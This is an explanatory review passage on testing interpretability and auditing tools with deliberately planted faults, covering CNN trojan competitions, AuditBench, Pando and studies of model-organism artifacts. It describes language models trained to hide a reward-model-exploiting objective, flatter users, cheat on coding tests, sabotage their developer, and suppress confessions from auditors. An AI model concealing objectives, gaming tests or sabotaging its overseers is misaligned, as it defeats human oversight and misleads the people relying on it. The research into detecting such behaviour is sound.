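For the combined tools' score of 49%, this gives k = 42%. But people shown a picture don't guess at random. They choose the option that looks most like it, even if the resemblance is accidental. TABOR's images were essentially noise, yet 45% of people chose jellybeans for the jellybean trojan. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like jellybeans than like the alternatives. Choosing by resemblance can also push scores below chance. With all nine tools, people chose the right style only 8% of the time, so the images were leading them to wrong answers.

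The true baseline therefore differs for each question. The researchers could have measured it by synthesising images for the same classes from a clean network and showing them to another group with the same answer options. If 40% of that group had chosen jellybeans, TABOR's 45% would be almost no evidence that its images helped people find the planted bug.

Participants in the questionnaire also had less to work out than a developer would. The researchers had already picked the class with the fault, out of 1,000, and participants knew that one of the eight answers was right. A developer would have to find the class and would have no list of answers to choose from. The human teams that audit language models for planted behaviour have no such list either.

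### Four triggers that nobody had disclosed

The researchers had kept four more trojans in the network secret. Finding these was the open-ended part of a competition that ran from September 2023 to March 2024. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* invited entrants to find them "by any means necessary", and the rules on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page allowed each entrant one guess per trojan.

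*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the guesses. Each column heading gives the class that a trojan produced, then its trigger.

| Entry | Lawn mower: spoon | Drum: carrot | Coho salmon: chair | Punching bag: potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
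| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct, so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Luck can't explain this, because the entrants had no list to choose from. The triggers were not especially strong, either. The chair trigger worked on only 17.6% of test images, but four of the five entries still identified it.

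Some of the wrong answers are informative about the network, even though they don't identify the planted bug. Boxing gloves go with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so SNAFUE probably found features that any good classifier would associate with those classes.

The two entries that found all four triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, starts with words that a language model listed as similar to the ImageNet classes. It then works like TCAV, except that CLIP supplies the direction for each word, so it needs no example images. It measures each word's effect on the score for a class such as "drum" in both networks and ranks the words by the difference. "Barrel" should raise the score in both networks, so its effects cancel out, while "carrot" should raise it only in the trojaned one.

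RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to make patches that cause the wrong answer, and chooses among them partly by comparing the predictions of a clean network with those of the network containing the planted bugs. The descriptions of the other three methods mention no clean network. FEUD discourages patches that resemble the target class, then uses CLIP to describe the result and an image generator to redraw it more realistically. Using a clean network would explain the pattern, but five entries and four triggers are too few to prove that it does. A developer may not have a clean network, because a fault in the original data will usually be present in every model trained on that data.

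In the main competition, entrants had to beat the 49% record on the 12 disclosed trojans, with 100 new participants answering the same kind of multiple-choice questions. RFLA-Gen2 set a new record, followed by FEUD, TextCAVs and Prototype Generation. TextCAVs helped participants less than FEUD did, although its inventor had used it to find all four secret triggers and FEUD had missed one. TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures, and participants may have found it hard to match the words to a picture of a patch or a texture. None of the methods made the style trojans reliably recognisable. Casper and colleagues say that either current techniques can't interpret such triggers or crowdworkers can't recognise them.

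The open challenge was much harder than the questionnaire but still easier than ordinary debugging. Entrants knew which four classes were affected and that each trigger was a natural object. The disclosed examples (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut) also suggested that the secret triggers would be everyday things. Every class in both parts of the competition had a trojan, so the competition didn't test whether people could recognize a class without one.

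## How is the test run on large language models?

Language models produce free text, so a tester can go beyond linking a word to a label and plant a belief, a rule for making decisions, or a habit such as flattering the user. Because the input may contain no word for a tool to highlight, an investigator (a person or another language model) talks to the model, applies tools to it, and writes a hypothesis about what the model learned.

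The papers on these tests speak of model organisms, not data staining. They call a test an auditing game if the investigator doesn't know the planted behaviour. The logic is the same as in the experiment by Sippy and colleagues, but each part of the procedure looks different:

| Part of the test | Stained review classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted item | "If both words appear, answer negative" | "Flatter the user" |
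| Training data | Reviews with changed labels | Conversations that show the behaviour, or documents that describe it |
| Reliance check | Predictions agree with the rule | The behaviour is more common than in the original model |
| Answer | Ranked list of words | Written hypothesis |
| Score | Share of planted words found | A judge's decision on whether the hypothesis is right |

The judge in recent tests is usually another language model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), whose main finding is that results depend strongly on how the tester trained the model, describes two ways to grade the results. In the blinded version, one language model reads a tool's output and writes a hypothesis about the planted behaviour without being told what it is. A second model, which is told, grades the hypothesis. The unblinded version skips the hypothesis and measures how much weight the tool's output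 gives to words related to the behaviour. A tool can do well on the unblinded test even if nobody could tell from its output which words mattered.

### Tools for questioning a model and looking inside it

The investigator's black-box tools get the model to write something it wouldn't write in an ordinary chat. With prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is to", and the model continues. User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text.

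White-box tools use the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Four kinds appear often in these tests:

- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a small number of features, chosen from a very large set. Each feature comes with a short description, usually written by a language model, such as "car brands and models".
- The logit lens uses the model's own last step, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token. Applying that step to an earlier layer gives the tokens the model would favour if it stopped there.
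- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, let an investigator pick a stretch of a conversation and ask the oracle about it in ordinary English.
- A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the activations to change how the model answers. To make one for honesty, a tester can subtract the activations for a dishonest reply from those for an honest one.

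*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes language-model investigators that choose among such tools themselves. For example, an investigator can train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the activations. Because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, the investigator can then turn the probe into a steering vector to see whether changing that part of the activations changes the model's behaviour.

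### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The fault they planted involved reward models, which developers use in training to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make systematic errors, and a language model can learn to exploit these errors by giving answers that score well but that people don't want.

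Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these errors and used adversarial training to make it conceal this objective. In adversarial training, trainers try to extract the secret and then train the model not to reveal it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

This shows that people can solve the problem, but four teams are too few to compare tools, and the same people can't play again because they already know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with language-model agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data, and use interpretability tools to examine its internal workings.

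A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many of them in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. With four independent agents, at least one would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴), so running many agents should have done better than 42% if the combining step always recognised the right answer. Apparently, a large part of the difficulty was picking the right hypothesis from among the wrong ones.

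Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to the agents' success. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning, so the investigator doesn't have to guess the exact words. In one published example, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. These results may somewhat overstate how well the agent works, because Anthropic developed it on the same game it used for the test. Searching the training data also requires access to it, which investigators outside the company that trained the model often lack.

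Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of the model for other researchers, and report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that it withstands black-box attempts to expose its objective. It is only one model with one kind of hidden objective, so a tool that works on it might fail on another model.

### Fourteen behaviours, each planted in four ways

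*AuditBench* provides 56 models to test tools on. All are versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, and another favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

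Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. These documents only describe the behaviour, but a model trained on them starts to show it when told that it is PRISM-4.

Many of these models would reveal the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their project announcement that the models confessed on about 9% of test prompts after transcript training and 51% after document training. They therefore had an automated questioner extract confessions, rewrote the answers to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models further using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the model to imitate the cleaned answers. KTO also taught it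 to avoid the original confessions, and the resulting models confessed less often. Combining the two planting methods with the two hiding methods gave four versions of each behaviour.

To check that the models had learned the behaviours, the researchers wrote 50 scenarios to bring out each behaviour and had a language model score the models' responses. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

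The training also planted a behaviour by accident. The first KTO models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's reply. An average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses flagged for this fault in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. An investigator who reported the invented replies in the first version would have been right but received no credit, because the judge was looking for the behaviour planted on purpose. The original Llama may also have quirks that an investigator could report correctly without receiving credit.

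### Which tools helped the investigator?

The investigator in *AuditBench* is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each run goes like this:

1. The investigator gets ordinary chat access to the target model and, in most conditions, one extra tool.
2. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens of its own.
3. It lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
4. A language model that knows the behaviour decides whether any of the ten is right.

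With 16 runs on each of 56 models, every tool gets 896 attempts. The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of the three black-box tools. In these, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, the target answers them all, and the investigator reads the results. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Access given to the investigator | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
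| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated questioning tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With ten guesses, an investigator could sometimes be right without contacting the model, for example by listing flattery and excessive agreement with the user. The published results have no baseline for how often this happens. Running the investigator on the original Llama and grading its guesses against all 14 behaviours would provide one. The comparison between tools is still fair, since every tool gets ten guesses.

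Scaffolded text completion leads the other tools because of its results on the models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the SFT versions of those models and 82.6% with the KTO versions. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. A model trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4 is likely to reproduce some of that material when it continues raw text, so the tool may have an unusual advantage on models trained this way.

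White-box tools helped on the same easy targets. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with SFT, changed it by less than a percentage point on transcript-trained models with SFT, and lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the KTO versions of both. Activation oracles and one type of steering were the most useful, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

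Some tools had large effects on single behaviours that don't show up in the averages. One document-trained model argued against AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, because the active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

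User sampling, which has the model write the user's side of the conversation, was the best tool for exposing the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. With the scaffolded version of the tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one.

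### Why good evidence can still lead to a wrong answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested tools without running the full investigation. In one such test, a judge who knows the planted behaviour decides whether each piece of a tool's output is strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that do well on these tests often fail to help the investigator, which the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the investigator doesn't use the tool enough. It never tried ordinary text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It also wasted prefilling on openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

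A tool can also distract the investigator from something it would otherwise have found. With chat alone, the investigator identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. When it also had summaries from Petri, it did so in only 37. In runs where it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

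Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. For this model, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge who knows about the cheating can easily see the connection, but the investigator missed it and asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The investigator also misread evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries of another model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which the investigator took for ordinary flattery.

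The gap is partly due to the investigator's limits. Sheshadri and colleagues say it may narrow as agents become more capable, and a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might have connected the programming features to cheating. A success rate therefore measures how well a tool works with a particular investigator.

### Tools that make the model describe itself

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, instead train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they planted. An older add-on of the same type missed some and consistently reported wrong behaviours in their place. The new one produced about half as many false reports as the older one.

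*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a limited part of the model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. The paper tests the method only in controlled settings and leaves comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

Few of these tests include models with nothing to find. One exception is *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), in which a person and an automated agent together identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, which made them easier to catch, and two harmless models are too few to measure the false alarm rate.

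### What if the investigator could simply have asked?

When an investigator does better with a sparse autoencoder than without one, the autoencoder's features may have revealed information found only in the model's internals. Or they may have suggested a question that the model would have answered truthfully anyway. In that case, a better questioner would have done as well without the tool. *Pando*, by Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this problem the elicitation confounder. To rule it out, a tester has to control how much the investigator can learn without the tool.

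Zhong and colleagues ran the test by planting simple decision rules. In one of their three scenarios, the model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether someone should buy it. Each description gives ten facts, called fields. Five have two values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price. The planted rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A one-field rule might be "yes if the car is used". The other two scenarios involve choosing films and judging whether a request breaks a policy.

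They planted each rule in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using 100,000 examples worded in about 1,000 different ways. They kept only the models that followed the rule on more than 95% of new examples. The models also differed in what they learned to say about their decisions:

- In the faithful setup, the training answers gave the true reason after the decision, such as "yes, because condition = Used".
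- In the no-explanation setup, the training answers contained only the decision.
- In the unfaithful setup, the decision was correct but the reason came from a different rule, which used none of the same fields.

Twenty models for each combination of three scenarios, four rule lengths and three setups make 720.

The investigator receives ten random inputs with the model's decisions and can't get more. In some conditions it also receives one tool's output for the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 then writes down its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 uses that rule to predict the model's decisions on 90 new inputs. The score is the share of predictions that are correct.

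### A ceiling on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve these predictions:

0 ≤ gain ≤ √(I(Y; W | D, V, X) / 2)

Here D is the set of observed decisions, V is the model's explanation, X is a new input, Y is the model's decision on it, and W is the tool's output. The gain is the increase in the best achievable accuracy when the investigator also has W. I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X.

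The gain can't be negative because the best investigator can always ignore the tool. The upper limit holds because a tool can improve predictions only by changing how likely a "yes" seems, and Pinsker's inequality limits how much a given amount of information can change that probability.

In an invented example, every used car the investigator has seen had cloth seats and got a "yes", and every new car had leather seats and got a "no". The rule might be "yes if used" or "yes if cloth", and both seem equally likely. If the two rules disagree on half of all unseen cars, the investigator can determine the answer when they agree but has to guess when they disagree, so its expected accuracy is 75%.

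A tool that shows which field matters raises this to 100%, a gain of 0.25. In the formula, settling a fifty-fifty question counts as ln 2, or about 0.69, of information. The tool does this for half the inputs, so I is about 0.35 on average, and the ceiling is √(0.35/2), or about 0.42. The true gain is well below that, so the formula gives an upper limit on the gain rather than an estimate of it.

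Now suppose the model truthfully explains that it said yes because the car was used. The investigator then knows the rule without the tool, so I is zero and the tool adds nothing. A test that allowed such explanations would make the tool look useless, even though its output hasn't changed. If only the investigator with the tool asked for the explanation, the test would wrongly credit the tool with what the explanation revealed.

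### What 720 models showed

The table shows average accuracy for the main methods. The two gradient methods, gradient saliency and relevance patching (RelP), score each field by how strongly it affects the model's preference for "yes" over "no". RelP changes how the calculation passes back through the network. Circuit tracing maps how features inside the model influence one another as it produces an answer.

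| Information given in addition to ten decisions | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

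Reading the explanations worked better than any white-box tool when the explanations were faithful. When they were absent or misleading, the gradient methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit, and some lowered average accuracy. Unfaithful explanations misled investigators, who did slightly worse than those given only the ten decisions.

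The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so small differences between methods mean little. The advantage of the gradient methods is more credible because it appears in all three scenarios. It also grows when the investigator has less evidence. With only three observed decisions, RelP's lead over using no tool was about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading.

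Still, part of this gain may not come from information inside the model. Zhong and colleagues also tried a program that uses no tool and no language model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% with no explanations and 78.5% with unfaithful ones, nearly matching RelP in the unfaithful case. The program has an advantage over GPT-5.1 because it is built on the fact that the rule is a small decision tree, which GPT-5.1 isn't given. But its score shows that the ten decisions contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them. A tool could therefore raise GPT-5.1's accuracy just by helping it use those decisions better. The formula doesn't rule this out, since it compares ideal investigators.

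Investigators' scores for identifying the fields in the rule are better evidence for the gradient methods. With no explanations, the average F1 score was 61.6% without a tool, 68.0% with the tree-voting program and 78.4% with RelP. The improvement was largest for rules with three or four fields. On four-field rules, RelP raised the F1 score from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, not far above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A four-field tree has 15 decision points, each with its own threshold or value, and an investigator who knows which four fields matter may still not know how the tree combines them.

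### Why did most of the white-box tools fail?

Zhong and colleagues argue that most of these tools show what the input is about, while the gradient methods show what affects the model's decision. One of their models answers yes if a car is used, regardless of its other attributes. For a used white BMW, RelP scored the car's condition highest, with price close behind. The sparse autoencoder reported features for BMWs, car models and the condition of goods. Those features would probably be active for any description of a used BMW, whichever rule the model followed.

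They tested this idea on the 80 car models without explanations by checking what makes a field's score high or low. Whether the field was part of the planted rule explained a further 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, beyond what the field's identity and value explained. The figure was 19% for gradient saliency and at most 2.3% for the other tools. With the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation, so some fields scored high in every model.

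The results show only that these sparse autoencoders and their feature descriptions were of little use to the investigator. The activations may still contain the rule in a form that another tool could read. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by adding up the active features whose descriptions mentioned it, so a feature that carried the decision but had the description "affirmative answers" would not count. The autoencoders also came from work on the original Gemma, so they may have had no feature for a rule that the model learned later. Mixing general text into the training, which might have kept the model closer to the original, didn't help.

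Karvonen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a tool that describes activations in plain English. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour. But of the cases where editing the prompt changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had a description that explicitly stated that the prompt caused the behaviour.

To see whether a better method was easy to find, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a programming agent, try to improve the investigator. The agent tested 78 versions over about 25 hours for roughly $600. The best version still relied on gradients and was only one or two points more accurate than RelP. More than 45 other attempts, including some with sparse autoencoders and attention weights, produced no improvement.

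None of these investigators could choose which inputs to test. In the example with the two possible rules, asking about one used car with leather seats would show which rule the model follows, without any tool.

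## Do results on planted bugs carry over to bugs that arise in ordinary training?

A test on a planted behaviour is informative only if a tool would find an accidental one in much the same way. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished language model further on thousands of texts about one subject. A model that picks up a bad behaviour by accident learns it from examples scattered among millions of others. If concentrated training leaves its own traces in the model, a tool can do well on the test by detecting those traces and then fail on accidental behaviours. Concentrated training may also damage the model, in which case the test could underrate the tool.

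This objection applies less to stained review classifiers. Sippy and colleagues trained them from scratch on ordinary reviews, and the stain affected only the reviews that contained both planted words.

### Traces in unrelated text

The clearest evidence of such marks comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for instance about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, and also misbehaved on other subjects. Another six gave hints about a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

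Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares each organism with the model it came from:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text.
2. Record their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the organism's, and average the result over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Translate each average difference into words. One way, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which tokens the model produces.
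5. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the organism's activations while it answers everyday requests.

Although web text is mostly not about cakes or cats, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens for the average difference were relevant to the subject of the training, at the position that worked best. With the difference added, the cat-loving model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

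Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an investigator, GPT-5, which could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second language model graded the investigator's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required identifying the broad subject, and higher grades required details such as a particular false fact. Investigators without the difference results received the models' ordinary answers to the same everyday requests.

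| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Difference results, no prompts of its own | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| Difference results, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Accidental faults probably don't leave the same kind of trace as planted ones, which would make this result less impressive for the tool. The researchers found little or no trace in models that had gone through broad chat training. Training on a single professional field left a weaker trace that they could still partly detect.

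In another test, they compared some of the organisms with a version of the model from before chat training. The difference between the models now included the effects of chat training as well as the false facts, but the investigator did about as well as before. A few tens of thousands of documents on one subject had left a clearer trace in the difference than chat training had.

### Overfitting to one subject

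Every document in the baking set is about baking. A model can therefore predict these documents better by representing baking at every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with it. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing only the part of the organism's activations that lies along the average difference, and putting the original model's value in its place:

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_organism

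Here h is a model's activations, and P is a matrix that keeps only their component along the average difference. Suppose the activations are two numbers, the original model has (1, 2), the organism has (4, 3), and the average difference is entirely in the first number. The corrected activations are then (1, 3), because the correction returns the first number to its original value and leaves the second at the organism's value.

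This correction made all three tested models worse at predicting the documents about false facts. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. It made the third, a small Gemma model, slightly worse at predicting web text, but so did the same replacement along unrelated directions.

The researchers also tried to prevent the trace by adding up to 80,000 pieces of web text to the 40,000 training documents. Adding only 4,000 made the trace much weaker, and with 40,000 the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. On a small Llama model, the first 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the level of the original model. But this model also learned the false facts less well, which may be part of the reason the tool found less. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing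 the planted behaviour, but say that other artifacts of narrow training may remain.

### One behaviour, seven training methods

Comparisons between training methods are hard to interpret if one method plants the behaviour more strongly than another. AuditBench, for example, did not equalise the strength of its planted behaviours. To address this, Andrzej Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 model organisms in *The Model Organism Lottery* and matched those with the same planted behaviour by how often they showed it.

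The three planted quirks were harmless: belief in eight false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The models were OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

Six of the seven methods train a finished model further. Each uses example conversations, invented documents or pairs of answers, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The methods that use pairs apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer to a prompt relative to the other answer.

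The seventh method reruns OLMo's own DPO stage after adding the quirk to some of the data. The model then learns the quirk along with everything else in that stage, which is closer to how an accidental fault would arise. But the researchers still chose the quirk and supplied examples that consistently supported it, while real data might support a fault only occasionally.

To match the versions, the researchers adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The OLMo versions mentioned submarines on 75% to 81% of military prompts, compared with 21% for the original model. For Italian food, the rates were 9% to 15%, compared with 3%. Across all the models in the main results, quirks appeared on an average of 0.14% of unrelated prompts. The researchers left out the submarine models trained on documents because an investigator could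 often guess the OLMo versions' quirk from their ordinary answers.

### Learning from another model's answers

The researchers also trained 96 models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Most teachers were organisms from the main experiment, and the rest were ordinary models instructed to show a quirk. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because with the same base model it might have picked up the quirk through hidden signals in the data, as the cat-loving model did from lists of numbers.

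The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk. The activations came from prompts that did not call for the quirk.

| Model | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Organisms, average over training methods | 41.1% |
| Organisms that learned the quirk during the normal DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Students of organisms trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of organisms trained on documents | 21.7% |
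| Students of organisms given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of organisms that learned the quirk during the normal DPO stage | 4.8% |

A developer who judged the activation oracle by its average over these model organisms would expect it to work about four times as often as it did on those with the most realistic training. Large differences in how often the models showed the quirk can't explain the gap, because the researchers had matched the models on that rate.

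The other tools gave broadly similar results. With steering, as with the oracle, the organisms that learned the quirk during the normal DPO stage scored lowest or second-lowest for essentially every quirk on both base models. The logit lens also tended to do worse on these organisms, except on the Italian food quirk. Distillation usually made quirks harder to recover with all three tools and with the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that allows for changes in how a model represents information from one layer to the next. However, the researchers ran steering and the two lenses on only some of the students. Sparse autoencoders produced too little valid signal to include in the main comparison.

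Szablewski and colleagues suggest that planted quirks may be easy to find partly because the training texts are stylistically odd. Distilling the quirk into a student model avoids passing on the odd style, because the student learns only from its teacher's answers, where the quirk appears in ordinary prose. Distillation also needs much less computing than repeating a training stage, so it is an efficient way to build a harder test.

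### Mixing in unrelated data doesn't always help

In the same study, mixing in unrelated data did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons on OLMo, the activation oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The logit lens tended to do somewhat worse on models trained with the mixed data, but many of its scores were too low to interpret. Among student models, mixing lowered the oracle's accuracy by an average of 17.4 points if the teacher had learned from conversations, and raised it by 9.8 points if the teacher had learned from documents.

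This differs from the reliable drop that Minder and colleagues found, perhaps because the tools and quirks were different. Another likely reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant, while the earlier experiment let it weaken as the share of unrelated data grew. That can't be the whole explanation, because in two of the earlier experiment's three models, the false facts weakened much less and the trace still shrank.

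Models trained to mention submarines were generally harder to diagnose when a language model had written the training data than when the researchers had adapted existing data, although both groups showed the quirk about equally often. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training method gave the hardest test. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the gaps between training methods are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers reshuffled the data only for the baking models, and the tools recovered little from any version of those.

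The activation oracle and the logit lens also generally did better when they could use differences from the original model, but a developer may not have a clean model to compare against. For Italian food, the oracle's scores varied widely between training methods when it had these differences, but were about the same for every method when it didn't.

All of these models are small and their quirks are benign, so the exact percentages may not apply to large commercial models. But a tool's score on models trained with one method is weak evidence of how well it will work on models trained with another, even when the quirk is the same. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways.

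### Is the model still normal?

Planting can also harm abilities unrelated to the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note by Daniel Tan and colleagues from June 2026, reports such damage in three public collections of organisms, including AuditBench. Most of the models still did well on a general knowledge test, but they followed instructions less accurately, predicted web text less well, and made less consistent choices in tests of their preferences.

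The most telling fault was that some AuditBench models repeated their training material. One responded to the prompt "Imagine a world" by discussing the lack of transparency of PRISM-4, the fictional assistant in its training documents. Of 18,584 completions from versions built on Alibaba's Qwen model, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory behind it. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. If the sample is typical, about 3% of all completions described the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

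An investigator can find such a behaviour by collecting enough text, without understanding why the model behaves that way. The leakage supports the suspicion that document training gave text completion an unusual advantage in AuditBench, although AuditBench's main results came from Llama and this leakage rate comes from Qwen. When a model learns a fault from ordinary data, that data would not usually include thousands of documents describing the fault.

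Some of the other evidence is weaker. Arcadia Alignment found that one Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. A researcher who worked on AuditBench replied that the team deliberately trained these models without reasoning, using a new chat format, which probably explains the failure. Another reader objected that models trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Predicting web text is also a doubtful measure for a model trained to hold conversations. These replies don't explain the leaked documents.

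### Three standards for a planted model

Wang, Bau and Wallace turn these worries into a set of checks in *How to train your model organism*. They compare an organism with its original model on three standards:

- Behaviour: how often it shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and how often when the trigger is absent.
- Capability: its scores on general knowledge, on the quality of its chat answers and, for a specialised model, on questions from its field.
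- Naturalness: whether a language-model judge can distinguish its reasoning on maths problems from the original model's, and whether the Activation Difference Lens brings up tokens related to the planted behaviour.

They convert most results to a scale on which 1 means "as good as the original" or "indistinguishable from it". For reasoning, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1, where d is the judge's accuracy. A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1, and a judge who is always right gives 0.

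By this measure, 80 car-buying models from Pando scored 0.467 for reasoning, which corresponds to a judge who is right about 77% of the time. Their chat quality was 85.7% of the original's. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted the same 80 rules again with DPO, and both scores improved significantly. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore be one reason the logit lens did so poorly in the original Pando tests.

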